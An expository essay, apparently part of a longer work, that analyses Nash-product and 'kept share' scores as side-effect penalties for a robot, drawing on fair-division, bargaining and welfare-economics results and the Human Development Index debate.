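Multiplication works much better for dividing goods than for dividing chores. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) starts from a known result about markets in which everyone has the same budget. For a wide class of preferences, such a market allocates divisible goods in the way that maximizes the Nash product, and nobody envies anyone. In the corresponding market for chores, everyone must earn the same amount by doing chores. The paper proves that this market's outcomes are critical points of the product of people's losses among efficient divisions, meaning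 those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A critical point can be a peak, a dip or neither. Minimizing the product leads to a division where it is zero, which the market never selects.

One of their examples has two people and three chores:

| | Chore a | Chore b | Chore c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to person 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cost to person 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The costs are (0, 4) if person 2 does everything and (5, 0) if person 1 does everything, so the product of costs is 0 in both cases. As we shift work efficiently from person 2 to person 1, the product rises to 2 at (1, 2) and 2.25 at (1.5, 1.5), dips to 2 at (2, 1), rises again to about 2.08 at (2.5, 0.83) and then falls to 0. These four intermediate divisions are all market outcomes. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest product, (1.5, 1.5), in which person 1 does a, person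 2 does b and they share c equally.

Maximizing the product of people's costs would be perverse without the restriction to efficient divisions, but that restriction makes the rule hard to use as a penalty. If the robot can choose only among routes A, B and C, the rule excludes C because A is better for Ben and no worse for Ana. It then selects B over A because the product of costs is 12 for B and 0 for A. But if inaction is available, it is the only efficient outcome for the bystanders. The rule then cannot compare A with B, although a penalty has to score both so that the robot can weigh them against its task reward.

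The number of market outcomes can also grow exponentially. Bogomolnaia and colleagues describe a case with six people and five chores that has 31 outcomes with different costs. They also prove that with at least four people and two chores, no rule that always gives a single answer can be efficient, envy-free and continuous. A small error in someone's estimated costs can therefore greatly change who does what.

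Reducing the work can even make someone worse off. In a two-person example from the same proofs, chore a is a burden of 1 for person 1 and 4 for person 2, while chore b is a burden of 4 for person 1 and 1 for person 2. Each could do their lighter chore at a burden of 1, so an efficient rule must leave at least one of them with a burden no higher than 1. Suppose that is person 1, and chore a then shrinks to a ninth of its size. If person 2 has a right to bear no more than half of what all the work would burden them, they can do at most 13/18 of chore b. Person 1 must do the other 5/18, which is a burden of at least 10/9 and so more than before. If it is person 2 whose burden was at most 1, the same happens to them when chore b shrinks. For goods with additive utilities, the market rule never makes anyone worse off when there is more to share.

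Bogomolnaia and colleagues explain why dividing chores isn't equivalent to dividing goods, even if we treat exemptions from chores as goods. Doing part of a chore is the same as being exempt from the rest of it, so n people have n − 1 exemptions to share for each chore. But nobody can use more than one exemption from the same chore, and ordinary goods have no such limit.

Their preferred rule also fails when everyone has to do the same amount of work. Garg and colleagues change C to 2 in their example, which makes every division efficient. The product of costs is then 1 − t², which is largest at t = 0. At that point, the second person does all of the harder chore at a cost of 1, although the first person's chore would cost them nothing.

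Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, prove that minimizing a function of people's losses cannot guarantee a division without envy if the function goes up whenever everyone's loss goes up. This covers the sum, the highest loss and the product of positive losses.

The simplest case of their proof has four divisible chores. Each costs person 1 one point. The first costs person 2 one point, and the others cost person 2 four points each. In any division without envy, person 1 has a cost of at least 1.5 and person 2 a cost of at least 5. Another division gives person 2 only the first chore, for costs of (3, 1). A rule that avoids envy must rank some envy-free division at least as high as (3, 1). But every envy-free division is worse for both people than costs of (1, 3), so the rule must rank (1, 3) above (3, 1). Swapping the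 names of the two people gives the opposite conclusion. The general proof uses more chores to show that no such rule can even keep envy below a fixed factor.

Eckart and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each person's cost by what all the chores together would cost that person, a number that doesn't depend on the outcome. The units cancel, and they then minimize a p-mean of the resulting fractions. A p-mean raises each number to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root, so a higher p gives more weight to the largest fraction. With n people and p of at least 1, nobody bears more than n^(1/p) times an equal share of the total cost, as they judge it. For 100 people, that factor is 10 when p = 2 and about 1.6 when p = 10. No single value of p guarantees everyone a cost no higher than an equal share.

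### What people keep

A harm penalty can use a similar fraction. Write b_i for bystander i's baseline value. That person's kept share is

k_i = (min(v_i, b_i) − z_i) / (b_i − z_i).

The denominator is the distance from the zero point to the baseline, and the numerator is how much of that distance remains after the robot acts. A share of 1 means no harm, 0.5 means that half the distance is gone, and 0 means that the person is at their zero point. The score K is the product of everyone's shares. With zero points at 0, the running example looks like this:

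| Outcome | Ana's share | Ben's share | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Route A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Route B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Route C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Route D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

Inaction now scores highest, route D scores below route B, and Ben's ruin on route C counts in full even though Ana loses nothing.

This formula combines published ideas using simple algebra, but nobody appears to have proposed it as a side-effect penalty. The zero point and the product come from Nash. The cap comes from the "penalized negative change" of Alamdari and colleagues, with inaction replacing the initial state.

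The ratio has a precedent in the Egalitarian Rule, which *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) compares with the market rule. In one of the paper's examples, two people share a good and a bad. An equal split gives them utilities of 1 and −2, and their maximums are 4 and 1. The Egalitarian Rule moves both people the same fraction of the way from the equal split to their maximum, in this case 3/7, which gives utilities of about 2.29 and −0.71. A kept share has the same form, with the zero point in place of the equal split and the baseline in place of the maximum, but K multiplies the ratios while the Egalitarian Rule equalizes them.

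A person's kept share can be positive even when the utilities in it are negative. Suppose Ana would need 4 steps if the robot did nothing, and the designer puts her zero point at 20 steps. If the robot leaves her with 8 steps, her kept share is (−8 + 20) / (−4 + 20) = 0.75.

Changing the units of Ben's scale does not change his share. If a designer replaces every number on the scale by a times that number plus d, with a positive, the numerator and the denominator are both multiplied by a, and d cancels. The value, the baseline and the zero point must all change together. Ben's 4 out of 10 on route A becomes 40 out of 100, or 45 measured between a zero of 5 and a baseline of 105, and his share is 0.4 each time.

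The size of the penalty is therefore also invariant. Under the plain product, changing Ben's units could make the robot switch routes. With K in place of F, route B's lead is 0.02 whatever the units. The weight α₂ is the most task reward the robot would give up to raise K from 0 to 1, the score for no harm. If route A earns 5 more task reward than route B, the robot takes B only when α₂ is above 250.

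Bystanders whom the robot doesn't affect no longer matter, because each has a share of 1. People who lose out whatever the robot does can still change its choice. If a third person keeps half on every route, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.21, so B's lead is half what it would be without that person. Scoring routes by the logarithm of K avoids this, because that person's loss then lowers every route's score by the same amount.

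The logarithm has its own drawback, because ln K is at most 0. The robot from the last section gets a reward of 0.5 for finishing and 0 for waiting. With ln K, finishing by route B gives it 0.5 − 0.87 = −0.37, so it waits forever, whatever units the designer uses. With K itself, finishing gives it 0.92, so it finishes. A designer who prefers the logarithm can penalize the robot for each step, so that waiting forever becomes the worst option.

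When the robot is unsure what Ben wants, the designer should compute his share under each guess about his value function and then average the shares. If the values are averaged first, the result depends on each guess's arbitrary units. Suppose two guesses are equally likely, both with a zero point of 0 and a baseline of 10, and a route leaves Ben at 8 under one and 2 under the other. Averaging the values first gives 5 out of 10, a share of 0.5. If we multiply the first guess's numbers by 10, the averages become 41 out of 55, and his share rises to about 0.75. Averaging the shares gives 0.5 in any units.

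Multiplying shares also fixes how small losses to many people weigh against a large loss to one. If 20 people each lose a tenth of what they had above zero, K is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, the same as if one person lost 88 percent and the others lost nothing. A designer who thinks the single large loss is worse has to change the rule, because changing the units doesn't affect this comparison.

Other rules also become scale-invariant once the designer uses kept shares. Adding the shares puts route A ahead in any units. Adding the squares of the lost shares, as in the method of Eckart and colleagues with p = 2, gives 0.36 for A and 0.25 for B, which puts B ahead because lower is better. So a designer who has chosen a baseline and a zero point for each person can get scale invariance without multiplying people's shares together.

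### The cap, and whether more harm can raise the score

Without the cap, the robot could make up for harming Ben by helping Ana. A route that left them with (20, 3) would score 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and beat route B. With the cap, it scores 0.3. The drawback of the cap is that all routes that leave everyone at or above the baseline score 1. Below the baseline, K ranks outcomes as the Nash product does, because the denominators are the same for every route.

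Making everyone worse off can't raise K if every person's baseline is above their zero point and no one's value is below it. K is then a product of shares between 0 and 1, and a person's share never rises when their value falls. K may stay the same if everyone remains above their baseline or someone is already at zero. Scale invariance makes some ties at zero hard to avoid. According to *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, weighted products are still the only continuous scale-invariant rankings when values can be zero, if we require only that an outcome better for everyone ranks higher.

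The guarantee fails if someone's baseline is below their zero point. Suppose Ben's zero point is −20 and his baseline is −25. Lowering his value to −30 harms him but doubles his share from 1 to (−30 + 20) / (−25 + 20) = 2. A program should reject any baseline below the zero point before it computes anything.

The guarantee also fails if the robot can push people below their zero points. With zero points back at 0, values of (−10, −10) give both people a share of −1, so the product is 1, the same as for no harm. If only Ben is below zero, at −5, and Ana is at 10, K is −0.5, and lowering Ana to 5 raises it to −0.25. Replacing negative shares with 0 prevents both errors, but K is then the same whether Ben is at his zero point or far below it.

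## Choosing each person's zero point

The kept share works only if each person's zero point lies below every outcome the robot will compare and moves with that person's scale. These two conditions still leave a wide choice. Ana's value on routes A and B is never below 7, so any number under 7 meets both conditions for her. But the robot's choice depends on which number the designer picks:

| Ana's zero point | Route A | Route B | Robot takes |
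|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 7 × 6 = 42 | B |
| 1 | 9 × 4 = 36 | 6 × 6 = 36 | either |
| 2 | 8 × 4 = 32 | 5 × 6 = 30 | A |
| 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 6 = 12 | A |

Ana loses 3 on route B in every row, but her proportional loss grows as her zero point rises, from 30 percent at 0 to 37.5 percent at 2. Ben's value is 1.5 times as high on B as on A, which offsets a proportional loss to Ana of up to a third. Her loss exceeds a third when her zero point is above 1.

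Ana prefers route A. Under the Nash product, she can't get route A chosen by inflating her units, but she can by persuading the designer that her zero point is 2.

Ben's zero point matters too. If Ana's is x and Ben's is y, B's product minus A's is

(7 − x)(6 − y) − (10 − x)(4 − y) = 2 + 3y − 2x,

so the robot takes B when x is below 1 + 1.5y. Raising one person's zero point favors the route that person prefers.

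### A worst state for everyone

In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Kaneko and Nakamura (1979) assume that some state, which they call the origin, is among the worst imaginable for every member of society. They rank outcomes by how far each person is above the origin, in proportional terms. The origin suits a penalty because every real outcome lies above it and it doesn't change when the robot gains or loses an option.

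But the worst imaginable state may be far below the outcomes being compared, and a distant zero point makes the product behave like the sum. With both zero points at −20, the robot takes route A, which scores 720 against 702 for the next-best route. Route C, which leaves Ben at 0 on the original scale, scores 600, only a sixth less than A. With both zero points at −100, C scores 4 percent less than A.

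People's worst states can also differ. If Ben's is −20 and Ana's is −1, A beats B by 264 to 208. If we swap these numbers, B wins by 189 to 150. The person with the lower worst state counts for less, because the same loss is a smaller share of their distance from that state.

In reinforcement learning, the lowest possible value often follows from the reward function. In the doll experiment of Alamdari and colleagues, each step costs an agent 1, so the worst case is never reaching the doll. Without discounting, that has a value of minus infinity, which can't serve as a zero point. With a discount factor γ, it has a value of −1/(1 − γ). An agent k steps from the doll has a value of −(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), so its distance above the zero point is

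γ^k / (1 − γ).

For two agents, the product is γ^(k₁ + k₂) / (1 − γ)², which depends only on the total number of steps. Leaving the doll 1 step from one agent and 7 from the other therefore scores the same as leaving it 4 steps from each, so the product no longer gives the robot any reason to spread the burden.

### The worst outcome within reach

A designer can instead set each person's zero using only the outcomes that could actually happen. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 1,535 dilemmas between two parties, such as an arms race over autonomous weapons. Payoffs run from −10 to 10, and one of the paper's three measures of welfare is a Nash product that sets each player's zero at their lowest payoff in the game. No factor can then be negative, and adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs doesn't change the product.

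This zero point works well enough for identifying the best outcome of a game. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. The Nash product is then 9 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 when only one player cooperates. The choice of measure also matters little in the benchmark, since the sum, the minimum and the Nash product agree on the best outcomes in 90 percent of its scenarios. But a penalty also has to rank the worse outcomes, and this zero point causes problems when it does.

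Over inaction and routes A, B and C, Ana's lowest value is 7 and Ben's is 0. Route B then scores 0, the same as route C, although B leaves Ana with 7 out of 10 and C leaves Ben with nothing. The scores also change when the robot gains options it would never use. Route D from the last section leaves Ana and Ben with (4, 2), and a new route E leaves both with 0:

| Options | Zero points | Route A | Route B | Better route |
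|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction, A, B, C | (7, 0) | 12 | 0 | A |
| The same and D | (4, 0) | 24 | 18 | A |
| The same, D and E | (0, 0) | 40 | 42 | B |

A door that opens onto route E changes which of the other routes the robot takes, even though E is the worst route for both people.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss the same problem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, where they use the Nash product to choose an action when someone is unsure which moral theory is correct. The theories take the place of the bargainers, and each theory's factor has an exponent equal to the person's credence in it. Since the bargaining is only a metaphor, no fact determines what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so the zero point must be chosen on other grounds. A robot's designer faces the same problem, because Ana and Ben are not bargaining either.

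In one of their examples, a grant-maker is unsure whether animals have moral status and receives four applications:

| Application | Value if all sentient creatures count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The migraine project is no better than any other application under either theory, so it shouldn't affect the choice among the other three. But it does if the grant-maker gives the theories equal credence and sets each theory's zero at its lowest available value. Without the migraine project, the zero points are 10 and 0, and disease eradication wins with 5 × 9 = 45 while the other two score 0. Adding the migraine project changes the zero points to −50 and 0, and cash transfers win by 600 to 585.

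Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the lowest values only over efficient options, so the migraine project has no influence. This doesn't fix the robot's penalty. If inaction is available, it is the only efficient option for Ana and Ben, so both zero points are 10 and any harm puts a person below theirs. If the robot has to take one of the three routes, the efficient ones are A and B, the zero points are (7, 4), and both routes score 0.

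Allowing lotteries breaks the tie in an odd way. If the robot takes A with probability λ, Ana's expected value is 3λ above her zero point and Ben's is 2(1 − λ) above his. The product is 6λ(1 − λ), which is highest at λ = 1/2. The sizes of the losses affect only the factor of 6, so the robot would toss a fair coin even if Ben had a thousand times as much at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that a fair coin toss is the result whenever two equally weighted parties disagree about two options and each party's zero is at its worse option.

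Zero points taken from the available options also depend on how a designer divides up decisions. In another of their examples, an agent must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a budget on homeless people or on reducing extinction risk. Each of two equally credible theories assigns high stakes to a different one of these decisions and low stakes to the other. If the agent takes the decisions one at a time, with zero at the worse option each time, maximizing the product leads to two coin tosses, which are worth 0 on average under both theories. If the agent treats them as a single choice among four combinations, maximizing the product leads to a compromise worth 9 under each theory. A robot makes many small decisions in a day, and a designer has no obvious way to determine which of them to group together.

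### The average outcome

The average over the available options is a less extreme reference point. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) uses it to assign scarce products to AI shopping agents. Each agent's zero is its average utility over the products, which is what it could expect if a lottery assigned them. An agent below zero is worse off than it could expect to be under the lottery, and the Nash product counts as 0 if even one agent is below zero.

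For Ana and Ben, the averages over inaction and the three routes are 9.25 and 5. Ben is 1 below his average on route A, and Ana is 2.25 below hers on route B, so both routes score 0 under Aldridge's rule. Route C also scores 0. If the designer leaves inaction out of the average, the zero points fall to 9 and about 3.33. Route A then has a positive score, but route B still doesn't. Listing two slightly different versions of route C as separate options would change the averages again.

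Aldridge's results suggest that such failures are common. If all the agents agree on which products are good, someone has to receive a below-average one, so every assignment scores 0. In a simulation with ten realistic shoppers and ten pairs of headphones, all the shoppers leaned toward the same features. Only six pairs were above average on the single score that the method uses to simplify their preferences, so no assignment could put all ten shoppers above zero on that score. Only 22 of 100 random markets had an assignment that put every shopper above zero. Even the assignments with the highest total utility left an average of 1.28 shoppers out of ten below their zero points.

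The problem is worse for a side-effect penalty. A good assignment of products to shoppers may rarely give anyone a below-average product, but a penalty has to compare bad outcomes, and many of those will be below average for someone.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also list a "random dictator" point, the expected result if one party, drawn at random, picks its favorite option. If the robot has to take a route, suppose Ana would pick A and Ben would pick B. Their zero points are then 8.5 and 5, and each route again leaves one of them below their zero point. But Ana is indifferent between A and C. If she picked C, Ben's zero point would fall to 3 and route A would have a positive score. The robot's choice would therefore depend on how Ana breaks the tie.

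### Inaction and threats

In bargaining, the natural zero is what happens without a deal. For a robot, that suggests using the outcome of inaction, an option Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention. This zero works when the robot's actions make everyone better off than inaction would, but not when they cause harm, as the last section showed.

The outcome without a deal can also depend on what each side threatens to do. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's bargaining theory to such cases. Each player first commits to a threat, and then they bargain, with the payoffs if both carry out their threats as the zero point. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) formalizes Nash's suggestion about which equilibria of this two-stage game to expect. It then applies similar reasoning to games that repeat indefinitely, where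 it is easier to explain why anyone would carry out a threat.

The theory may predict what two people will agree to, but it rewards the ability to hurt others. Suppose Ana and Ben bargain over the robot's route, starting from zero points of 0, and Ana can threaten something that would leave her at −1 and Ben at −3. Route A then beats route B by 77 to 72. Ana gets the route she wants because her threat would harm Ben more than it would harm her.

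Sen (1970), in *Collective choice and social welfare*, objects to treating such a bargain as a social ideal. His example is a labor market with high unemployment, where workers may accept terrible wages because they would starve without a job. Suppose a worker and an employer split 100 a day and the employer gets nothing without a deal. The product is highest when the worker gets 70 if they could earn 40 elsewhere, but 50 if they have no other income, so the worker who needs the money more gets less. Under the penalty, if Ben's fallback drops from 0 to −1 because he has nowhere else to go, the robot switches from B to A, by 50 to 49, and leaves him worse off.

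Roemer (1986), in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice*, argues more broadly that bargaining theory reduces a situation to people's utilities and discards facts about needs, rights and resources on which justice depends. A fallback of −1 looks the same whether Ben was unlucky, made a bad decision or had his savings stolen by Ana. Scanlon (1986), replying in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, disputes other parts of Roemer's paper but generally agrees with his criticisms of bargaining theory.

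Zero points based on threats also give people a reason to make their threats stronger. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos study parties who spend resources on "guns" that improve their threat payoffs but leave less to share, and compare bargaining solutions by how efficient the results are. Changing the solution doesn't always help. Kalai and Kalai show in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* that all the major solutions with variable threats coincide in two-person games where the players can transfer utility to each other, as they roughly can with money. The forum writer Diffractor looks for alternatives in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions* and treats the problem as open.

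Bystanders have usually not agreed to bargain with a robot or with each other, so their power to make threats is a poor measure of how much protection they should get.

### Choosing the reference point and the solution together

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, observes that arbitrators need a disagreement point, but theories of arbitration rarely explain why disagreement would lead to the chosen point. His example is two roommates in the only available apartment in town. If they can't agree on house rules, they still have to live together, and nobody can say in advance how that will go.

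Vartiainen's answer is to derive the reference point from the set of possible outcomes. Out of all pairs of possible outcomes, including lotteries, his rule selects a solution s and a reference point r that maximize

(s₁ − r₁) × (s₂ − r₂),

where r is no better than s for either person. He proves that this is the only rule that satisfies versions of Nash's conditions, including scale invariance, in which the pair takes the place of a single solution. The proof covers two people.

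With inaction and the three routes available, the rule selects inaction. The reference point is (7.5, 5), the expected result of taking B with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6, and the product for inaction is 2.5 × 5 = 12.5. Ben is below his reference value on route A, and Ana is below hers on route B. If the robot has to take a route, the rule selects A. The reference point is then (9, 2), and route B would put Ana 2 below her reference value.

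Both results reasonably answer Vartiainen's question of what two people should settle on. But the rule requires only that the reference point be no better than the solution, so the reference point may be better than other outcomes that a penalty needs to rank. It also moves when the options change, sometimes in a jump.

### A fixed floor

The remaining approach is to choose a condition that means the same thing for everybody and doesn't depend on what the robot can do. Death is one candidate, and losing all one's options is another. The designer describes the condition as a state and takes each person's value in that state as their zero point. If the same value function supplies both the value and the zero point, rescaling it changes both alike. Opening or closing route E doesn't change the zero point.

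The value function has to give the floor a sensible value, and a simple one may not. If each step gives a reward of −1 and death ends the process, the return after death is 0, which is higher than the value of −3 for someone three steps from a doll. The zero point would then lie above ordinary life. If the floor is being stuck forever without reaching the doll, its value is −1/(1 − γ), and the product again depends only on the total number of steps. A designer may therefore have to collect separate evidence on how people compare the floor with everyday losses.

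It is hard to decide how low to set the floor. Suppose the designer sets it at death, which has a value of −990 for both Ana and Ben. Route A scores 994,000 and route B scores 993,012, so the robot takes A. The product again comes close to a sum of losses, but with each person's loss divided by that person's distance to the floor. If Ben's floor is at −490 instead, his losses count about twice as much, and the robot takes B, which scores 494,512 to A's 494,000. A designer who sets each person's floor at death is in effect treating the distance between an ordinary day and death as equally important for everyone. That may be a defensible ethical assumption, but it doesn't follow from scale invariance.

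Setting the zero point closer to everyday life, such as at losing the use of the kitchen for a day, makes ordinary harms count as large proportional losses. But the robot may then do something worse than the zero point, such as injuring someone, and the product can't measure how much worse. A count of the goals a person can still reach has a natural zero, when they can reach none, but using it requires a different measure of value.

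For a harm penalty, a fixed floor is still the best of these zero points. The worst imaginable state also doesn't depend on the robot's options, but it is harder to describe and tends to be further away. Every zero computed from the available options either moves when an irrelevant option is added or leaves some outcomes at or below zero, and several do both.

### Who gains from a false zero point

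If people report their own zero points, they have a reason to report high ones. Suppose Ana claims 2 when her true zero is 0, which gets her route A. If Ben then claims 1, route B wins with a product of 25 to A's 24. If Ana raises her claim to 6 and Ben raises his to 3, A wins by 4 to 3. If Ben goes up to 3.5, B wins by 2.5 to 2. If Ana claimed 7, B's product would be 0, and if Ben claimed 4, A's would be. Anyone who can persuade the designer that a route leaves them at their zero point can therefore veto it, unless every other route also scores 0.

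Computing zero points from the available options doesn't prevent this. When route E sets Ana's zero, she can report that E would leave her at 2 instead of 0. That raises her zero point to 2 and gets her route A. The lie doesn't hurt her, because the robot never takes E. It is also hard to detect, because people don't usually gain by making a bad outcome sound better than it is.

Aldridge found that a simulated shopper could gain by lying in a working system of this general type. The shopper, a student on a budget, ended up 9.55 below their zero point after reporting truthfully. A search through 200,000 possible false reports found one that left the student 24.06 above it. The opportunity came mainly from the algorithm, which compresses each shopper's preferences into a single score and ignores the rest, so having a designer set the zero points would not have removed it.

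A fixed floor gives people less to lie about because the floor condition is the same for everyone, but they can still exaggerate how close they are to it. Someone who really is close, because of poor health or very little money, should get more protection under this rule, so the designer can't ignore such claims. Medical or financial evidence would be better than an unsupported number.

Weights don't reliably limit the influence of zero points. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a condition under which the product is highest for an option favored only by a very unlikely theory, despite that theory's small exponent. Suppose one theory has 99 percent credence and the other 1 percent, and that switching from the first theory's favorite option to the second's lowers value by 1 unit on the first theory's scale and raises it by 1 unit on the second's. If the zero point is 200 units below the worse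 option for the first theory and 0.01 below it for the second, the product is higher for the second theory's favorite. The switch reduces the first theory's distance above zero by about half a percent and multiplies the second's by 101, which is the larger effect even when raised to the power 0.01.

### Testing a range of zero points

A designer rarely knows anyone's exact zero point, so it makes sense to recompute the robot's choice over a plausible range. The table shows the better of routes A and B for nine combinations of zero points. It leaves out route C, which would put Ben below zero in the last column.

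| | Ben's zero: −3 | Ben's zero: 0 | Ben's zero: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's zero: −3 | A | B | B |
| Ana's zero: 0 | A | B | B |
| Ana's zero: 3 | A | A | B |

With many bystanders, a full table is impractical. Three candidate values for each of 20 people already give about 3.5 billion combinations. Fortunately, comparing two outcomes over a whole range takes only two calculations. For each person, B's factor divided by A's is

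(value on B − zero) / (value on A − zero).

Raising a person's zero point increases this ratio if they do better on B and decreases it if they do better on A. The least favorable case for B therefore puts the zero point at the bottom of the range for everyone who does better on B, and at the top for everyone who does better on A. If B still wins in that case, it wins for every choice of zero points within the ranges. The opposite settings give the least favorable case for A.

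Suppose Ana's zero point is somewhere between −1 and 0.5, and Ben's is between −0.25 and 1. The case least favorable to B has Ana's at 0.5 and Ben's at −0.25. Route A then scores 9.5 × 4.25 = 40.375 and route B scores 6.5 × 6.25 = 40.625, so the robot should take B throughout both ranges. If Ana's zero point could be as high as 2, A would score higher there with Ben's at −0.25. The choice would then depend on the uncertain zero points, and the designer would need better evidence about Ana or a person to make the decision.

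The test should include the task reward, because zero points also affect how strict the penalty is. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same zero point, the weight α₂ is 10, and all three routes earn the same task reward. Using the product of kept shares, K, the robot acts only if the task is worth more than the loss in K times 10:

| Shared zero point | K on route A | K on route B | Task reward needed to act |
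|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 7.6 |

A task worth 5 would therefore go ahead with a zero point of −3 but not with a zero point of 0, although the harm to Ana and Ben is the same on each route. A designer who revises the zero points has to set α₂ again, even if the ranking of the routes stays the same.

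## What happens when someone is at or near zero

The robot may bring someone close to their zero point even if the designer sets the zero points carefully. Suppose Ana stays at 10 while Ben drops from 10 to 0.1, and both zero points are 0. A small gain for Ben then counts 100 times as much as an equal gain for Ana, because it is a 100 times larger share of his value than of hers. When the score is the logarithm of the product, a person's marginal weight (the rate at which the score rises with their value v) is 1/(v − z), where z is their zero point. This weight is 10 for Ben and 0.1 for Ana.

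The ratio of 100 is the same for the product, its square root and its logarithm. But a penalty adds the score to a task reward, so the size of each weight matters as well as the ratio:

| Score | Weights of Ana and Ben, both at 10 | Weights when Ben is at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 10, 10 | 0.1, 10 |
| Square root of the product | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 5 |
| Logarithm | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 10 |

Under the plain product, Ben's misfortune leaves his own weight unchanged and cuts Ana's to a hundredth of what it was. With α₂ = 1, the robot would once have given up 10 units of task reward to spare Ana a loss of 1, but now it would give up only 0.1. Under the logarithm, Ben's weight rises a hundredfold and Ana's stays the same, which is closer to what a designer who wants to protect vulnerable people would expect.

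The plain product can become too small to deter harm even when nobody is near zero. If, whatever the robot does, 100 bystanders each lose a tenth of what they had, K, the product of kept shares, can't exceed 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. With α₂ = 100, the added penalty for ruining all of them would be worth less than 0.003 units of task reward.

Estimation errors also matter more near zero. Suppose Ben would end up at 0.1 on either of two routes, but the robot estimates 0.2 for one of them. The error doubles the product for that route, so the robot would choose it even if that route cut Ana's value almost in half. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking of the routes unchanged.

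### How far the protection goes

It is tempting to think of the product as giving each person something close to a veto. How close depends on the number of people. If one of n people keeps a share x and the others keep everything, K is x, and the geometric mean of the shares is x^(1/n). If everyone keeps the same share s, the geometric mean is s. The two outcomes therefore tie when s = x^(1/n):

| Number of people | One person keeps 1%: ties with everyone keeping | One person keeps a millionth: ties with everyone keeping |
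|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 25.1% |
| 100 | 95.5% | 87.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 98.6% |

With 100 people, the robot would leave one person with a millionth of what they had rather than take 13 percent from everyone. Each further tenfold cut to that person's share counts only as much as everyone losing about another 2.3 percent.

A robot that averages the shares treats leaving one person in 100 with 1 percent as being as bad as everyone losing about 1 percent. A robot that uses the minimum treats it as being as bad as everyone losing 99 percent. With the product, the equivalent loss is 4.5 percent, much closer to the figure for the average. Under the product, one person's loss outweighs every loss that leaves the others above zero only if that person is left with exactly zero.

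### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index shows what such weights do with real data. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which publishes the index, gives each country separate scores between 0 and 1 for life expectancy, schooling and income. The index was the average of the three scores until 2010, when it became their geometric mean. It multiplies dimensions of one country's development, not the values of different people, so it is better evidence about how the formula behaves than about fairness between people.

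*Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2012) found that the new index gives much less weight to longevity in poor countries, relative to rich ones, than the old index did. In an earlier article, *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011), the implied value of an extra year of life expectancy is $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average annual income by 52 cents and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore have improved the country's score.

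The Zimbabwean figure is easy to reproduce. The 2010 index measured life expectancy from a zero of 20 years, and the logarithm of income from a zero at $163. Zimbabwe's life expectancy was 47 years, or 27 above zero, so one more year would increase that distance by 1/27. Its income was $176, so the logarithm of its income was only ln(176/163), or 0.077, above zero. Increasing that distance by 1/27 takes a rise of 0.0028 in the logarithm, or about 50 cents of income.

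Averaging the same three scores would have given a price of about $18. Keeping the geometric mean but moving the income zero to $100 would have given about $3.70. The $163 zero was itself an income recorded for Zimbabwe (Anand, *Recasting Human Development Measures*, 2018), so the country was bound to be close to it. UNDP now uses $100, and in its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) it justifies the low figure by the large amount of subsistence production that official statistics miss.

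Zimbabwe had the lowest score in 2010, at 0.14, followed by the Democratic Republic of the Congo at 0.24. To catch up, Zimbabwe had to increase the product of its three scores about fivefold. Ravallion calculates in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?* that this would take a life expectancy of 154 years, or 41 years of schooling, or an income of $240. That income is 36 percent above Zimbabwe's $176, but five times as far from the zero on the logarithmic scale.

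Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office responsible for the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, arguing that the index measures people's capabilities and is not a welfare function. If one dimension can't fully make up for another, a country's weakest dimension has to count for more. He attributes the huge gap between countries to how little extra income adds to capabilities in rich ones. That explains the $9,000 better than the 51 cents, because the averaged index also uses the logarithm of income and gives $18 for Zimbabwe.

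Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answers that every composite index has trade-offs, given by the ratios of its marginal weights, and that another formula could limit substitution with less objectionable trade-offs. Saying that the score is not a welfare function wouldn't help for a side-effect penalty, because the robot would still act on the trade-offs.

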